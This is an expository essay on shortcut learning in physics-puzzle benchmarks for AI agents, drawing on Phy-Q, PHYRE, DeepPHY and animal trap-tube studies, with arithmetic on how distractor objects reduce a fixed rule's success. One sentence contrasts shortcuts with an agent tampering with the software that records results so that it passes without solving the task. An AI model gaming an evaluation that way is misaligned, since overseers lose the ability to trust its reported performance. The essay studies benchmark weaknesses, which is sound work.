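# Shortcuts in physics-based benchmarks for AI agents, and whether distractor objects close them

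## Physics tasks for agents and what counts as a shortcut

A physics-based benchmark is a set of simulated puzzles that an AI agent solves by acting on objects. The agent launches, drops or places something, the simulator computes the result, and the agent succeeds if that result meets the puzzle's goal. Researchers take a high success rate as evidence of physical reasoning, the ability to predict how objects will roll, fall, collide and support each other.

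That inference can fail. Suppose the block to hit in every puzzle of a set happens to be the only one with a clear path to it. An agent that always shoots at the block with a clear path will score well without working out any physics. Some designers try to prevent this by adding distractors (objects that the intended solution does not need) and by changing the layout from puzzle to puzzle. How well either measure works depends on how the designers built the puzzles.

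### Angry Birds and PHYRE

In the video game Angry Birds, the player shoots birds from a slingshot at green pigs. The original is not open source, so researchers use Science Birds, a clone built with the Unity game engine and the Box2D physics engine. *Physics-Based Task Generation through Causal Sequence of Physical Interactions* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) credits Science Birds to Ferreira and Toledo. A group at the Australian National University built its testbed Phy-Q on a clone of this kind, and *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) describes the task in full.

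The world is two-dimensional and deterministic. The slingshot stands on the left. The rest of the scene contains pigs, blocks of wood, ice or stone that a collision can move or break, and platforms that nothing can move or destroy. Birds, pigs and blocks have health points, which collisions reduce, and an object disappears when its points reach zero. Each action is one shot, for which the agent chooses where the slingshot releases the bird and, if the bird has a special power, when to trigger it. The agent passes the task if it destroys every pig with the birds provided. It receives a screenshot, or a list of outlines and colours, but no masses or friction values.

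In the simplest tasks the bird can hit the pig directly, while others need a chain of events. Gamage and colleagues define a rolling scenario in which the bird hits a round block, which rolls along a surface and then strikes and destroys the pig. They also require that the bird cannot hit the pig directly and that the block does not fall on the way. The round block is the target block, the object that the agent must hit first to start the intended chain. It must be reachable, meaning that a shot can hit it with no obstacle in the way.

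Xue and colleagues deliberately designed the tasks to require little precision in aiming. They supply a module that plans trajectories, and an agent that knows the right physical rule can succeed by shooting at a particular object rather than a precise coordinate. This makes the comparison with human players fairer, but it also reduces many of the tasks to a choice among a few objects, and an agent that picks the right object for a bad reason still passes.

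*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019), a sparser benchmark from Facebook AI Research, has the agent place one ball, or two in a harder tier, into a flat scene of simple shapes and then watch. The task is solved if two specified objects touch for at least three seconds. After a failure the scene resets and the agent may try again, but agents that need fewer attempts score higher.

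### Templates and the two kinds of test

Designers make task templates, and a program generates many tasks from each template by shifting positions and sizes. Phy-Q has 75 templates covering 15 physical scenarios, such as rolling, falling and bouncing, with 100 tasks per template. PHYRE has 25 templates in each tier, also with 100 tasks per template. In Phy-Q, the program moves the objects within a suitable range and adds distractors at random positions, subject to constraints that the developers wrote for each template, such as which objects a shot must be able to reach. The 100 tasks of a template therefore share one solution and differ slightly in geometry.

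Templates allow two kinds of test. In a within-template test, the agent trains on some of a template's tasks and is tested on others. Xue and colleagues, who call this local generalization, train on 80% of the tasks and test on the rest. In a cross-template test, the agent faces templates it never saw in training. In PHYRE's version, the training tasks may not contain the physics that the test tasks need, so a low score could mean poor reasoning or an unlucky split. Phy-Q's version, which Xue and colleagues call broad generalization, takes the training and test templates from the same scenario, so the physical rule stays the same while the arrangement differs.

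Agents' scores on PHYRE depend heavily on whether they are tested within templates or across them. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, a survey by Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023), lists scores for PHYRE's standard learning agent on the one-ball tier of 77% within templates and 37% across them. The best later methods in the survey reached 86% and 56%. Those numbers are old, and the gap alone doesn't show that the agents used shortcuts, given the problem with PHYRE's splits. But within-template tests clearly leave room for shortcuts. One of Bakhtin and colleagues' baseline agents has no model of gravity or collision. It tries random actions during training, counts how many training tasks each one solves, and at test time replays them in order of past success. In the within-template test, it keeps a separate ranking for each template.

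### What counts as a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from work on neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a decision rule that performs well on test data resembling the training data but fails on systematically different data, where the intended solution would still work. The paper's toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, it fell to random guessing because it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes.

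A model could have sorted the original pictures equally well by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data shows that shape is the right rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually agree on it.

The definition needs adjusting for physics benchmarks, where the question is what a pass is evidence of. Here, a shortcut is a rule that solves a benchmark's tasks by using a pattern in how the designers built them, without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Shortcuts can survive a within-template test because its data resemble the training data. A cross-template test uses different data, but it exposes a shortcut only if the new templates break the pattern that the shortcut relies on.

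The definition is awkward to apply to rules of thumb that a physicist would also use, such as "if there is a round block, shoot it". Datalab and Eagle's Wing, two heuristic agents (programs that play by hand-written rules and do not learn), contain something close to this rule. Xue and colleagues found that these two agents had the highest pass rates (shares of tasks solved) of all the agents on rolling tasks, although their developers had never seen the Phy-Q tasks. It is odd to call the rule a shortcut, because it rests on the fact that a round object keeps travelling after a push that would barely move a square one.

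If the round block sits on a slope that runs away from the pig, the physicist tries something else, but an agent that has only the rule still shoots the block. The rule had worked for that agent only because the designers placed round blocks where rolling helps, so for that agent it is a shortcut. The same rule can summarize an understanding of physics in one agent and be a shortcut in another, and only tasks where the usual pattern no longer matches the physical mechanism can distinguish the two. Xue and colleagues hope agents will learn what they call strategic physical rules, but they also warn that success within a template may reflect a memorized special-purpose heuristic.

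An agent's success can also prove little even when it uses exactly the rule the designers intended. The heuristic agent Pig Shooter, which aims straight at the pigs, did exceptionally well on the two scenarios where a direct hit is the solution. Xue and colleagues left both scenarios out of their overall score because they considered these tasks straightforward for any agent with a trajectory planner.

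Taking a shortcut is different from tampering with the software that records the results, because an agent that takes a shortcut does destroy the pigs. An agent that tampers with the software can pass without destroying any, and distractor objects cannot prevent this.

### The trap tube

Animal researchers ran into shortcuts decades before AI researchers did. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story from a personal communication in which rats seemed to tell subtly different colours apart in a maze but were actually smelling the paint. Bakhtin and colleagues cite physics puzzles for monkeys, apes and birds as forerunners of PHYRE. Researchers long argued over how to tell whether animals that solved one of these puzzles, the trap tube, understood causes or were following a rule.

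*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) tested four capuchins that already knew how to push a reward out of a tube with a stick. The new tube had a hole in the middle with a small trap under it, and the reward lay next to the hole. Pushing from one end brought the food out, and pushing from the other dropped it into the trap. Each monkey had 140 trials. Three stayed at chance, while the fourth, Rb, reached 95% success over the last 60 trials. Further tests showed that Rb was following a distance rule, inserting the stick into the end farther from the food. This rule always works when the trap is in the middle and the food is beside it, so a monkey can succeed without paying attention to the trap.

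Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, repeated the task with five chimpanzees. Two succeeded, and a second experiment ruled out the distance rule, so the researchers favoured causal understanding as the explanation. But according to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, another rule, "always push the food away from the trap", still worked after the trap was moved to the side and the food to the middle.

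To detect that rule, experimenters turned the tube upside down, so that the trap sat above the food and could not catch it. Pushing from either end then got the food out. *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes* (Martin-Ordas and Call, 2009) describes mixed results. In some studies the animals kept avoiding the harmless trap, and researchers concluded that they had learned a rule about its appearance. In others the animals stopped avoiding it. In *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task* (2006), Mulcahy and Call let apes rake the food towards themselves as well as push it, and two orangutans and one chimpanzee then avoided the trap only when it could catch the food.

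An animal that avoids a harmless trap still gets the food every time, so it has no reason to drop the habit, whether or not it understands that the trap is harmless. Adult humans also avoid the side of a table with a hole in it, even when the hole cannot catch the reward. The opposite result is hard to interpret as well, because an animal that stops avoiding the trap may be treating the inverted tube as a new problem.

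Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, used a tube with two traps, one on each side of the food. The bird could pull the food either way, and a bird that pulled the wrong way lost it. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) describes the four designs. A working trap had a black disc at the bottom and held the food. A trap with the disc at the top let the food slide across, and a trap without a disc let it drop through to where the bird could collect it.

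| Design | Traps in the tube | Change to the tube | Correct pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | disc at bottom; disc at top | none | across the disc at top |
| B | disc at bottom; no disc | none | into the trap with no disc |
| C | disc at top; no disc | both ends blocked | into the trap with no disc |
| D | disc at top; no disc | tube resting on the shelf | across the disc at top |

Seven of the eight rooks learned their first design, A or B, within 30 to 140 trials, and all seven then solved the other one immediately. They could have done so without understanding the physics, because "keep away from the disc at the bottom" solves both designs. Designs C and D have no such disc, and the birds must pull away from the remaining disc in C and towards it in D. Over 20 trials on each, six of the seven birds performed at chance. One solved both, which the researchers called suggestive evidence of sophisticated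 physical cognition, perhaps by abstracting a rule.

The extra trap in designs A and B did not expose the birds' rule, even though a wrong pull now lost them the food, because one visible feature still marked the trap to avoid. Exposing the rule took tasks in which no single feature gave the answer. But Martin-Ordas and Call point out that new elements in those tasks, such as the plugs in the ends of the tube, may impair an animal's performance for reasons unrelated to what it understands. They preferred to change only the hole. Eight apes that had already mastered the trap tube got an identical-looking one with no opening between tube and trap, and four of the apes stopped avoiding the trap. Those four successes are informative, but the other four results are as hard to interpret as those from the inverted tube, because avoiding the fake trap again lost the apes no food.

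Another way to test whether an agent has learned a cause or only a visual rule is to keep the visual pattern and remove the physical connection. Seed, Hanus and Call report that six chimpanzees and six bonobos chose between two strings, one intact and one with a gap, each tied to food. Eight of the twelve learned to pull the intact string. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the real strings, and the experimenters stuck an intact and a broken piece of string on top of the lid in the matching places. The cue looked almost the same and predicted the food just as well, yet none of the twelve learned to use it in 100 trials. So the apes' success with the visible strings can't have come from the look of the gap alone. The network that sorted stars from moons, by contrast, readily learned an arbitrary cue, since it relied on position, which has nothing to do with being a star.

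## How a fixed rule comes to solve a physics task

Physics benchmarks can contain arbitrary cues, like the positions of the stars and moons, even when their designers are careful. Every puzzle needs a solution, and most must also exclude solutions that would make them too easy. These requirements shape the layout in the same way in puzzle after puzzle. An agent that learns the resulting pattern can solve the puzzles without reasoning about the physics.

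### From a written scenario to a game level

Most benchmarks start from hand-drawn templates. Gamage and colleagues built a generator for Angry Birds levels that starts instead from a short formal description. The description lists physical interactions in causal order, then restrictions on what may happen along the way. The vocabulary has six interactions (hit, roll, fall, slide, bounce and destroy) and two restrictions (one object cannot hit another, and an object cannot fall).

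The program first turns each part of the description into a demand on the layout. For the Rolling scenario, the demands are these:

| Part of the description | Demand on the layout |
|---|---|
| The bird hits a round block from the left | The block lies on the bird's path, to the right of the bird |
| The block rolls to the right on a surface | The block starts on the left of the surface |
| The block hits the pig from the left | The pig lies on the block's path, to the right of the block |
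| The block destroys the pig | None yet; the program checks this later by simulation |
| The bird cannot hit the pig from any direction | Obstacles stand in the bird's paths to the pig |
| The block cannot fall as it moves | The surfaces under the block touch and form a continuous path |

The program drops redundant demands and puts a platform under any movable object that would otherwise fall when the level starts.

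At this stage the objects have no coordinates. The program translates each demand into compass-like relations between them, usually in one of several possible ways. "To the right of" can mean east, north-east or south-east, so two such demands allow nine combinations. The program picks one at random and checks that it is possible.

To do this, the program splits the relations into a horizontal and a vertical part and draws each as a graph, with arrows between points on the objects. In a Rolling task, the horizontal graph has arrows from the bird to the block and from the block to the pig. If the arrows in either graph form a loop, some point would have to lie to the right of itself or above itself, which is impossible, so the program tries another combination. If neither graph has a loop, it solves for a set of positions.

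Positions that satisfy every relation can still make a bad level, because the block might miss the pig or hit it too gently to destroy it. So the program loads the level into the game's physics engine and shoots at the round block. The slingshot allows a continuous range of shots, so the program can't try them all. It tries only shots at full stretch, aimed at a few points on the block. Two trajectories lead to each point, so three points give six shots.

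During these simulations, the program tracks health points to confirm that the collision destroys the pig. If an object has to lie on another object's path, the program moves it to the place that the most simulated paths pass through, then checks the spatial relations again. Finally, to prevent forbidden hits, the program works out which of the bird's paths lead to the pig and adds platforms to block them, while keeping the intended sequence possible. If any step fails, the program goes back and tries another combination of relations.

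The program then adds distractors and fires the intended shot as a final check. When Gamage and colleagues switched this check off, the intended shot solved an average of 91% of the levels in the group of scenarios that includes Rolling. With the check on, every finished level has at least one winning shot at the target block.

### The unobstructed-block rule

Before distractors are added, a Rolling level contains a bird, a round block, a pig and some platforms. Platforms cover the paths to the pig, but the path to the block is clear, since the level would otherwise have no solution. An agent that follows the unobstructed-block rule, "shoot a block whose path is clear", will therefore pick the right object in every level of this kind. It can do so without information about whether round objects roll, which way the surface slopes or whether there is a pig.

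The rule picks an object, but the agent still has to choose a shot. The final check guarantees only that one shot at the block works, so an agent could still hit the right block at the wrong point and fail. Even so, choosing among a handful of shots is much easier than predicting what the block will do.

If a level has only one block, the agent can solve it with the rule "shoot the block", without checking whether the path is clear. Checking becomes necessary when the level also contains blocks that the bird cannot reach.

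Designers can't easily remove this pattern, because a Rolling task requires a clear path to the target block and a blocked path to the pig. If something blocked the path to the block, the task would have no solution. If the path to the pig were open, the agent could shoot the pig directly and the task would no longer test rolling. Both requirements still hold when a designer moves the block, tilts the surface or rearranges the platforms.

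The same rule works for other kinds of physics. In the Falling scenario, the bird knocks a block off something and onto the pig. In the Sliding scenario, it pushes a square or triangular block along a flat surface into the pig. Both descriptions contain a single block and forbid the bird from hitting the pig, so "shoot the block" picks the right object when there are no distractors.

I think this is more damaging than the failure on Rolling alone.

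Gamage and colleagues sort tasks by the type of physical interaction so that researchers can see which kinds of physics an agent handles well. On levels like these, an agent that only follows one fixed rule would appear to have mastered rolling, falling and sliding.

The rule doesn't work in the Bouncing scenario, where the bird has to rebound off a sloping platform and there is no block to shoot. The longer scenarios have several blocks. In one, a round block rolls into a second block, which then falls onto the pig. The description rules out the bird hitting the pig, but not the second block. If the bird can reach both blocks, the rule no longer gives a single answer, though knocking the second block down directly might destroy the pig anyway.

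Gamage and colleagues give this rule as an example of a pattern that agents might exploit, but they don't report any agent that learned it. The Rolling example therefore shows that the tasks would allow such a shortcut, but doesn't establish whether real agents use it.

Phy-Q's handmade templates have the same imbalance. According to Xue and colleagues' solution notes for a Rolling template and a Sliding template, the bird cannot reach the pig from the slingshot, so the agent must send a block into the pig. Other Phy-Q templates offer a choice of blocks, so the unobstructed-block rule fails, but a different rule can work. One template in the relative weight scenario has a small and a large round block, and only the small, lighter one can roll as far as the pig. An agent following the rule "shoot the smaller circle" would choose the right block in that template and in a second one, which Xue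 and colleagues use to test agents trained on the first. Even their cross-template test would therefore not expose the rule in this case.

Two other templates in the same scenario work better as a pair. The correct block to shoot is the lower one in the first template and the upper one in the second, so an agent that always shoots the lower block passes the first and fails the second.

### Fixed actions and direct shots

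PHYRE's memory agent uses even less information. From a list of 10,000 random actions, it replays those that solved the most training tasks. In the cross-template test, it tries them in the same order on every task, without using the picture of the scene. On the one-ball tier it scored 18.5, against 13.0 for an agent that acts at random. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the two agents on ten different splits of the templates, and the memory agent scored higher on all ten.

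The score is a weighted average of the percentage of tasks an agent solves within *k* attempts, for every *k* from 1 to 100. The weight for each *k* is log(*k* + 1) − log(*k*), so the first ten values of *k* account for about half the total weight. An agent that needs more than ten attempts on every task therefore scores below 50. Within ten attempts, the memory agent solved 15.2% of the tasks and the random agent solved 6.8%.

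So some ball placements work in many scenes, including scenes from templates the agent had not trained on. The effect is modest. PHYRE's standard learning agent, which does look at the scene, scored about twice as high as the memory agent. On the two-ball tier, the memory agent scored 3.7 and the random agent scored 2.6, but the memory agent solved slightly fewer tasks within ten attempts.

In the within-template test, the memory agent scored 2.4 on the one-ball tier, far below the random agent's 13.7. This is strange because the memory agent ranked actions separately for each template by their past success, and trying them in that order should work at least as well as trying them in random order. The paper's supplement shows the same low score on all ten splits and gives no explanation.

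The supplement describes how Bakhtin and colleagues tried to avoid a "master solution", a single action that solves nearly all the tasks in a template. They tested a million random actions on each template and counted how many tasks each action solved. They concede that tasks with a shared design will almost inevitably share some solutions. The lack of a master solution could explain a mediocre score, but not one as far below chance as 2.4. Until that score is explained, it isn't evidence that memorized actions fail within a template.

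Language models can also score well with a fixed action. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, all of which take images and text as input, in six physics environments. In one, a pool simulator, the model chose one of three speeds and one of nine types of spin, and had up to 15 attempts. GPT-4o-mini, an old, small OpenAI model, solved 100% of the tasks. Random play solved 48%, which suggests that the tasks were easy.

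Xu and colleagues call the perfect score misleading. The models kept shooting at full power along the most direct path to a pocket, and they rarely used spin to control where the cue ball went next. The simulator had no randomness and GPT-4o-mini's output hardly varied, so the model could repeat a shot that happened to work. In Cut the Rope, a puzzle game that depends on timing, the same model solved 8% of the levels, while random play solved 11%.

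Pig Shooter's results show how much a rule's success depends on which tasks a benchmark includes. This heuristic agent picks a pig and a trajectory at random and fires straight at the pig. Its exceptional results came on the two direct-hit scenarios, which the overall Phy-Q score leaves out. For each of the other thirteen, Xue and colleagues subtract the average human pass rate from the agent's and divide by the standard deviation among the human players. They average the thirteen results and rescale them so that average human performance is 100 and random play is 0.

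Pig Shooter scored −2. One human standard deviation on this scale is 13.58 points, so random play is about 7.4 standard deviations below the human average and Pig Shooter about 7.5. Pig Shooter probably did slightly worse than random play because something blocks the way to the pig in many of these tasks. A shot at the pig hits the obstacle, while a random shot occasionally hits a useful block. Pig Shooter also failed all the levels that Xue and colleagues took from the 2021 Angry Birds competition.

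Blocking the direct shot at the pig can close one shortcut and open another. The kind of obstacle that defeats Pig Shooter also makes the unobstructed-block rule work, because a block becomes the obvious thing to shoot at.

### Why learning agents pick up easy rules

People wrote Pig Shooter's rule by hand, but a learning agent has to find its rules through training, and the training signal in these benchmarks contains little information. The learning agents in Phy-Q receive a reward of 1 if they pass a task and 0 if they fail, which shows whether a shot worked but not why. The standard learning agents choose among 180 release angles, all with the slingshot at full stretch. A neural network estimates the value of each angle from the current scene, and at test time the agent takes the angle with the highest estimate.

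Suppose one agent shoots any block it has a clear path to, while another works out which block will roll into the pig. In Rolling levels without distractors, both shoot the same block. If they also hit it in the same way, they receive the same reward on every task, so training on reward doesn't favour the second agent. Adding more levels of the same kind won't help, because the two agents behave identically on those too. The rule an agent learns therefore depends on other things, such as the network's architecture and the training method.

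Two properties of a feature help to predict which rule the network learns. Its predictivity is how reliably it points to a successful action in the training tasks, and its availability is how easily the network can extract it from its input. In the Rolling levels, "is a block" and "will roll into the pig" are equally predictive because both pick out the same object, but "is a block" is more available. Some of Phy-Q's agents receive the scene as a grid with a separate layer for each of 12 object types, so they can read a round block's position almost directly from the input. To predict the roll, the network would have to combine the block's shape, the slope, the force of the hit and the distance to the pig.

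When two features are equally predictive, a network tends to rely on the one that is easier to extract. The network that sorted stars from moons did this when it used position and ignored shape. A network could rely on the easier feature even when it is slightly less predictive. Once the network gets most of its training tasks right with that feature, few errors remain to push it towards the harder one.

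A network might never learn the unobstructed-block rule. The rule is easy to state, but following it requires the agent to trace a curved path past every platform in the scene. It may be easier to find the round shape and aim at it, and easier still to learn that a narrow range of release angles usually works, since each template varies the objects' positions only within a limited range. PHYRE's memory agent can beat chance using a list of actions, without any information about the scene. A designer who guards only against rules that are easy to state could therefore miss shortcuts that take less computation.

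Training agents on what happens between the action and the outcome might help. PHYRE's simulator gives agents pictures of what happened after each action, but its standard learning agent learns only to predict success or failure from the starting scene and the proposed action. Bakhtin and colleagues say that agents should use these pictures, and they suggest adding a model that predicts how the scene will develop. Learning to predict the block's path could lead a network to represent rolling. But Xue and colleagues cite a study of physical reasoning in which more accurate predictions did not necessarily lead to better choices of action.

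It is unclear how much the Phy-Q agents relied on easy features. The learning agents beat the heuristic agents within templates but lost to them across templates. Xue and colleagues reasonably take this as further support for the claim that deep learning agents often exploit spurious statistical patterns, but they did not test which patterns their agents used. An agent that had learned some real physics too narrowly, for example how a block rolls down a ramp but not how it rolls along flat ground, could produce a similar gap.

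### Hand-written rules that contain physics

A fixed rule is not always a shortcut. Xue and colleagues discourage rules that apply only to Angry Birds, but they argue that the heuristic agents' rules are "highly generalizable". Their evidence is that these agents did better than the learning agents on the cross-template test, although none of the developers had seen the Phy-Q tasks.

The rules vary in how much physics they contain. Datalab aims at pigs, structures or round blocks, depending on the state of the game, the possible trajectories and the birds it has left. Eagle's Wing shoots at pigs, round objects high up, structures, or wherever it estimates a shot will destroy the most blocks. Bambirds has nine strategies, including toppling objects like dominoes, hitting blocks that support something heavy, and hitting blocks that protect a pig. Datalab scored 7 on Phy-Q, Eagle's Wing 12 and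 Bambirds 14.

Each agent tended to do well where its rules matched the physics of the scenario. Bambirds had the highest pass rates on falling tasks and on tasks where the agent must first clear a path. Xue and colleagues attribute this to its analysis of the spatial relations between blocks and pigs, and to its rule about protective blocks, which no other heuristic agent had.

In *AI Birds*, Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023) describe how their program Bambirds works. The program turns a screenshot into a list of facts, such as "this ice block supports that stone" and "this stone is above that pig". It then applies rules to the facts. One rule is that if the bird destroys a support, the object on top will fall, so if a pig is underneath, the program proposes a shot at the support.

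Bambirds estimates each proposed shot's chance of success. It gives full confidence to a direct shot at a pig that the bird can freely reach, and low confidence to a shot that has to bounce off a wall. Pig Shooter also fires directly at pigs, but it does so whether or not anything is in the way.

Rules of this kind can do better than a detailed simulation. Wolter and colleagues compare Bambirds with IHSEV, an agent that simulates the physics of its shots. In the 2016 competition, IHSEV beat Bambirds in the quarter-final by about 471,000 points to 280,000. The levels became more complex in later rounds, and Bambirds won the final by about 451,000 to 289,000. Wolter and colleagues explain that small errors in the estimated positions and parameters can completely change how a complicated structure collapses. A rough rule about supports doesn't depend on those details.

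This is a good argument that hand-written rules can encode real physical knowledge, but the evidence from Phy-Q is weaker than it looks. The developers had built their agents for a competition in the same game, and Xue and colleagues conclude that Phy-Q's scenarios are common in the competition's levels. If level designers usually put round blocks where rolling helps, a rule that relies on this habit will also work in Phy-Q, whether or not it works anywhere else.

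Phy-Q contains tasks where an agent that always prefers round blocks will choose wrongly. In one template from the shape difference scenario, the agent can choose a round block or a triangular one, and the triangular one is correct because its edges can reach the pig.

A rule can also be correct physics and still lead to the wrong move. Wolter and colleagues describe a level in which two wooden pillars stand between the slingshot and a pig, with stones above them. The player gets a blue bird first, then a yellow one. The yellow bird can break through both pillars and hit the pig. The blue bird can destroy only one pillar, after which the stones fall and make the level unsolvable. The rule about supports is correct, since the stones do fall, but the right move is to waste the blue bird. Bambirds cannot foresee this, so it tries the bad shot, fails, and looks for an alternative the next time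 it plays the level.

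## What an inserted distractor does to a fixed rule

The unobstructed-block rule solves a Rolling level because the bird can reach only one block. If it could reach several, the agent would need another way to choose between them. Gamage and colleagues add distractors to their levels so that the rule alone won't be enough. Whether this works depends on how many distractors there are, whether the bird can reach them, and how closely they resemble the target block.

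### How the programs place distractors

The generator adds distractors after it has fixed the position of every object that the solution needs. It places a random number of them at arbitrary positions where whatever lies underneath can hold them still. Then it fires the intended shot at the target block and outputs the level if the shot works.

This last check tests whether the solution still works with the distractors in place. A level fails if a distractor blocks the bird or stops the rolling block. The check doesn't test whether the distractors could mislead an agent, so a distractor behind a platform, where no shot can reach it, passes as easily as one right in front of the slingshot.

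Gamage and colleagues describe the distractor step in a few sentences. They don't give the range of the random number or say whether it can be zero. They also don't say which shapes the program draws or whether the bird can reach the distractors.

Two earlier benchmarks from the same group, Phy-Q and the closely related *Hi-Phy* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021), which has 65 templates, use a similar step. Both papers describe adding various objects at random positions while "ensuring that they do not alter the solution of the task". A Phy-Q developer could use a template's hand-written constraints to make a distractor reachable, but Xue and colleagues don't say that anyone did.

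The requirement that distractors leave the solution unchanged conflicts with their purpose, because the safest way to meet it is to place them well out of the way, where they are also least likely to be shot at.

### The chance of picking the right block

None of the three papers calculates how much the distractors should lower the success rate of the unobstructed-block rule, so the arithmetic below is new. It assumes that a shot at the target block always solves the task and that a shot at a distractor never does. In practice, an agent can hit the target badly and fail, and some shots at a distractor succeed by accident.

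If a level contains the target block and *k* reachable distractors, an agent that picks a reachable block at random picks the target with probability 1/(1 + *k*). One reachable distractor cuts the rule's success rate from 100% to 50%, and four cut it to 20%.

An unreachable distractor doesn't change the rule's choice, because the rule never considers it. It only affects an agent that shoots at blocks without checking the path. The code that Xue, Pinto and colleagues released with Phy-Q does part of this check. Its trajectory planner returns two trajectories for a point the bird can reach and none for a point it can't. The documentation doesn't specify whether the planner accounts for obstacles. If it doesn't, the agent can request the outlines of the platforms and compare each trajectory with them.

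Distractors are equally ineffective against an agent that ignores the blocks and repeats a release angle that worked in training. A distractor could stop that agent only by blocking the bird's path, and designers rule this out when they require that the intended shot still work.

When a program scatters distractors at random, the number of reachable ones varies from level to level. Let there be *m* distractors, each reachable with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* are reachable is C(*m*, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(*m* − *k*), where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* objects from *m*. The rule's average success is the sum of these chances, each multiplied by 1/(1 + *k*). Since C(*m*, *k*)/(*k* + 1) equals C(*m* + 1, *k* + 1)/(*m* + 1), the sum simplifies to

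(1 − (1 − *q*)^(*m* + 1)) / ((*m* + 1)*q*).

With four distractors that are each reachable half the time, this gives a success rate of 0.39. The rate would be one in three if exactly two distractors were reachable in every level, but in 5 levels out of 16 at most one is reachable, and those levels raise the average.

| Distractors (*m*) | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
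| 1 | 95% | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 77% | 58% | 33% |
| 4 | 82% | 61% | 39% | 20% |
| 8 | 68% | 41% | 22% | 11% |

The number of objects in a level is therefore a poor guide to how often the rule fails there. The rule is still right 68% of the time with eight distractors that the bird can rarely reach, but only 33% of the time with two that it can always reach. The Angry Birds papers give neither *m* nor *q*, so the table can't show how well the rule would do on their levels.

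### More than one try

Agents that may try a level again can shoot each block in turn. With *a* tries and no repeats, the chance of hitting the target block is *a*/(*k* + 1), or 1 if there are at least as many tries as reachable blocks. Five tries therefore cancel the effect of four reachable distractors. Even an agent that chooses a block at random each time, ignoring its earlier shots, would hit the target within five tries 67% of the time.

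Whether shooting each block in turn raises an agent's score depends on how the benchmark counts attempts. Phy-Q gives heuristic agents five attempts at each task and averages the results. With four reachable distractors, an agent that shoots each block once succeeds in one of its five attempts and scores 20%, which is also the average score for a single random guess. Learning agents get only one attempt at each test task.

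Phy-Q scores human players differently. They also get up to five attempts but stop once they pass, earning 100% for a pass on the first attempt and 20% for a pass on the fifth. If the credit falls evenly in between, trying the blocks one by one earns 60% on average. Xue and colleagues also report the share of tasks that people passed within five attempts, and on that measure the same search scores 100%. It would score about 79 out of 100 under PHYRE's formula, which favours early successes.

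A mindless search against four distractors can score 20% with one attempt and 100% with enough retries. A designer who wants to allow retries has to add more distractors or penalize wrong attempts.

### Refined rules and matched distractors

Reachable distractors improve the training signal, because an agent that shoots any reachable block now sometimes fails, and training leads it to a better rule. But the better rule needn't involve much physics. It can use any easy feature that separates the target block from the distractors.

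In a Rolling level, the target block is always round, so the agent can learn a new rule, which is to shoot the reachable round block. Of the generator's four kinds of block, two are round, one is square and one is triangular. Suppose it draws distractors equally from the four kinds and the bird can reach half of them. Then only a quarter are both round and reachable, and only those can make the new rule pick the wrong block. The formula still applies if *q* is the chance that a distractor has every feature the rule requires. With four distractors, *q* = 0.25 gives 61%, compared with 39% for the original rule.

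The rule can be narrowed further to "shoot the reachable round block on a surface that leads to the pig". If one distractor in ten fits that description, the rule is still right 82% of the time with four distractors present. Each added condition lets the agent ignore more distractors.

A distractor can make a rule fail only if it is matched, meaning it shares the features the rule uses to pick out the target block.

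| Rule | Distractor that can defeat it |
|---|---|
| Shoot a block whose path is clear | Any reachable block |
| Shoot the round one | A reachable round block |
| Shoot the round one on a surface that leads to the pig | A reachable round block on such a surface that stops short of the pig or hits it too gently |

Randomly scattered objects will often match the rule at the top of the table but seldom the one at the bottom. A designer usually has to deliberately build a round block that sits on the right kind of surface and still fails.

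Phy-Q contains deliberate decoys of this sort, but they are part of the templates, not the randomly added distractors. In one relative height template, two square blocks rest on rectangular blocks, one tall and one short. Only the square on the short block will fall through a gap onto the pig. Both squares look like reasonable targets, so an agent has to compare the height of the support with the gap or learn that the square on the shorter block is always the right target.

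The shape difference scenario has four templates, and its decoys share a weakness. According to the solution notes of Xue and colleagues, the choices are as follows:

| Template | Correct object to shoot | Decoy | Use in the cross-template test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Triangular block | Circular block | Training |
| Second | Circular support | Square support | Training |
| Third | Circular block | Square block | Testing |
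| Fourth | Triangular support | Square support | Testing |

An agent that prefers triangles to circles, prefers circles to squares and ignores everything else would choose correctly in all four templates. It could learn both preferences from the training templates. The ranking leaves out the physical reasons for the correct choice, which differ between templates. In the first, the triangle's edges can reach the pig. In the fourth, breaking a triangular support lets a round block roll off, while breaking a square one doesn't. Nobody has shown that an agent learned this ranking, and a stray triangular distractor within reach could make the ranking fail. Still, the example shows that a plausible decoy doesn't close a shortcut if it always differs from the right object in the same visible way, as the harmful trap did in the rooks' first two designs.

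### When a refined rule amounts to physical knowledge

With further refinement, a rule for Rolling might be to shoot a reachable round block that rests on an unbroken surface, if the surface runs level or downhill to the pig, nothing stands in between, and the block is heavy enough to do damage. A person who always followed this rule would know a fair amount about rolling. It is more detailed than the rule agents are meant to learn from this Phy-Q scenario, which is that circular objects have to roll along a surface to a target.

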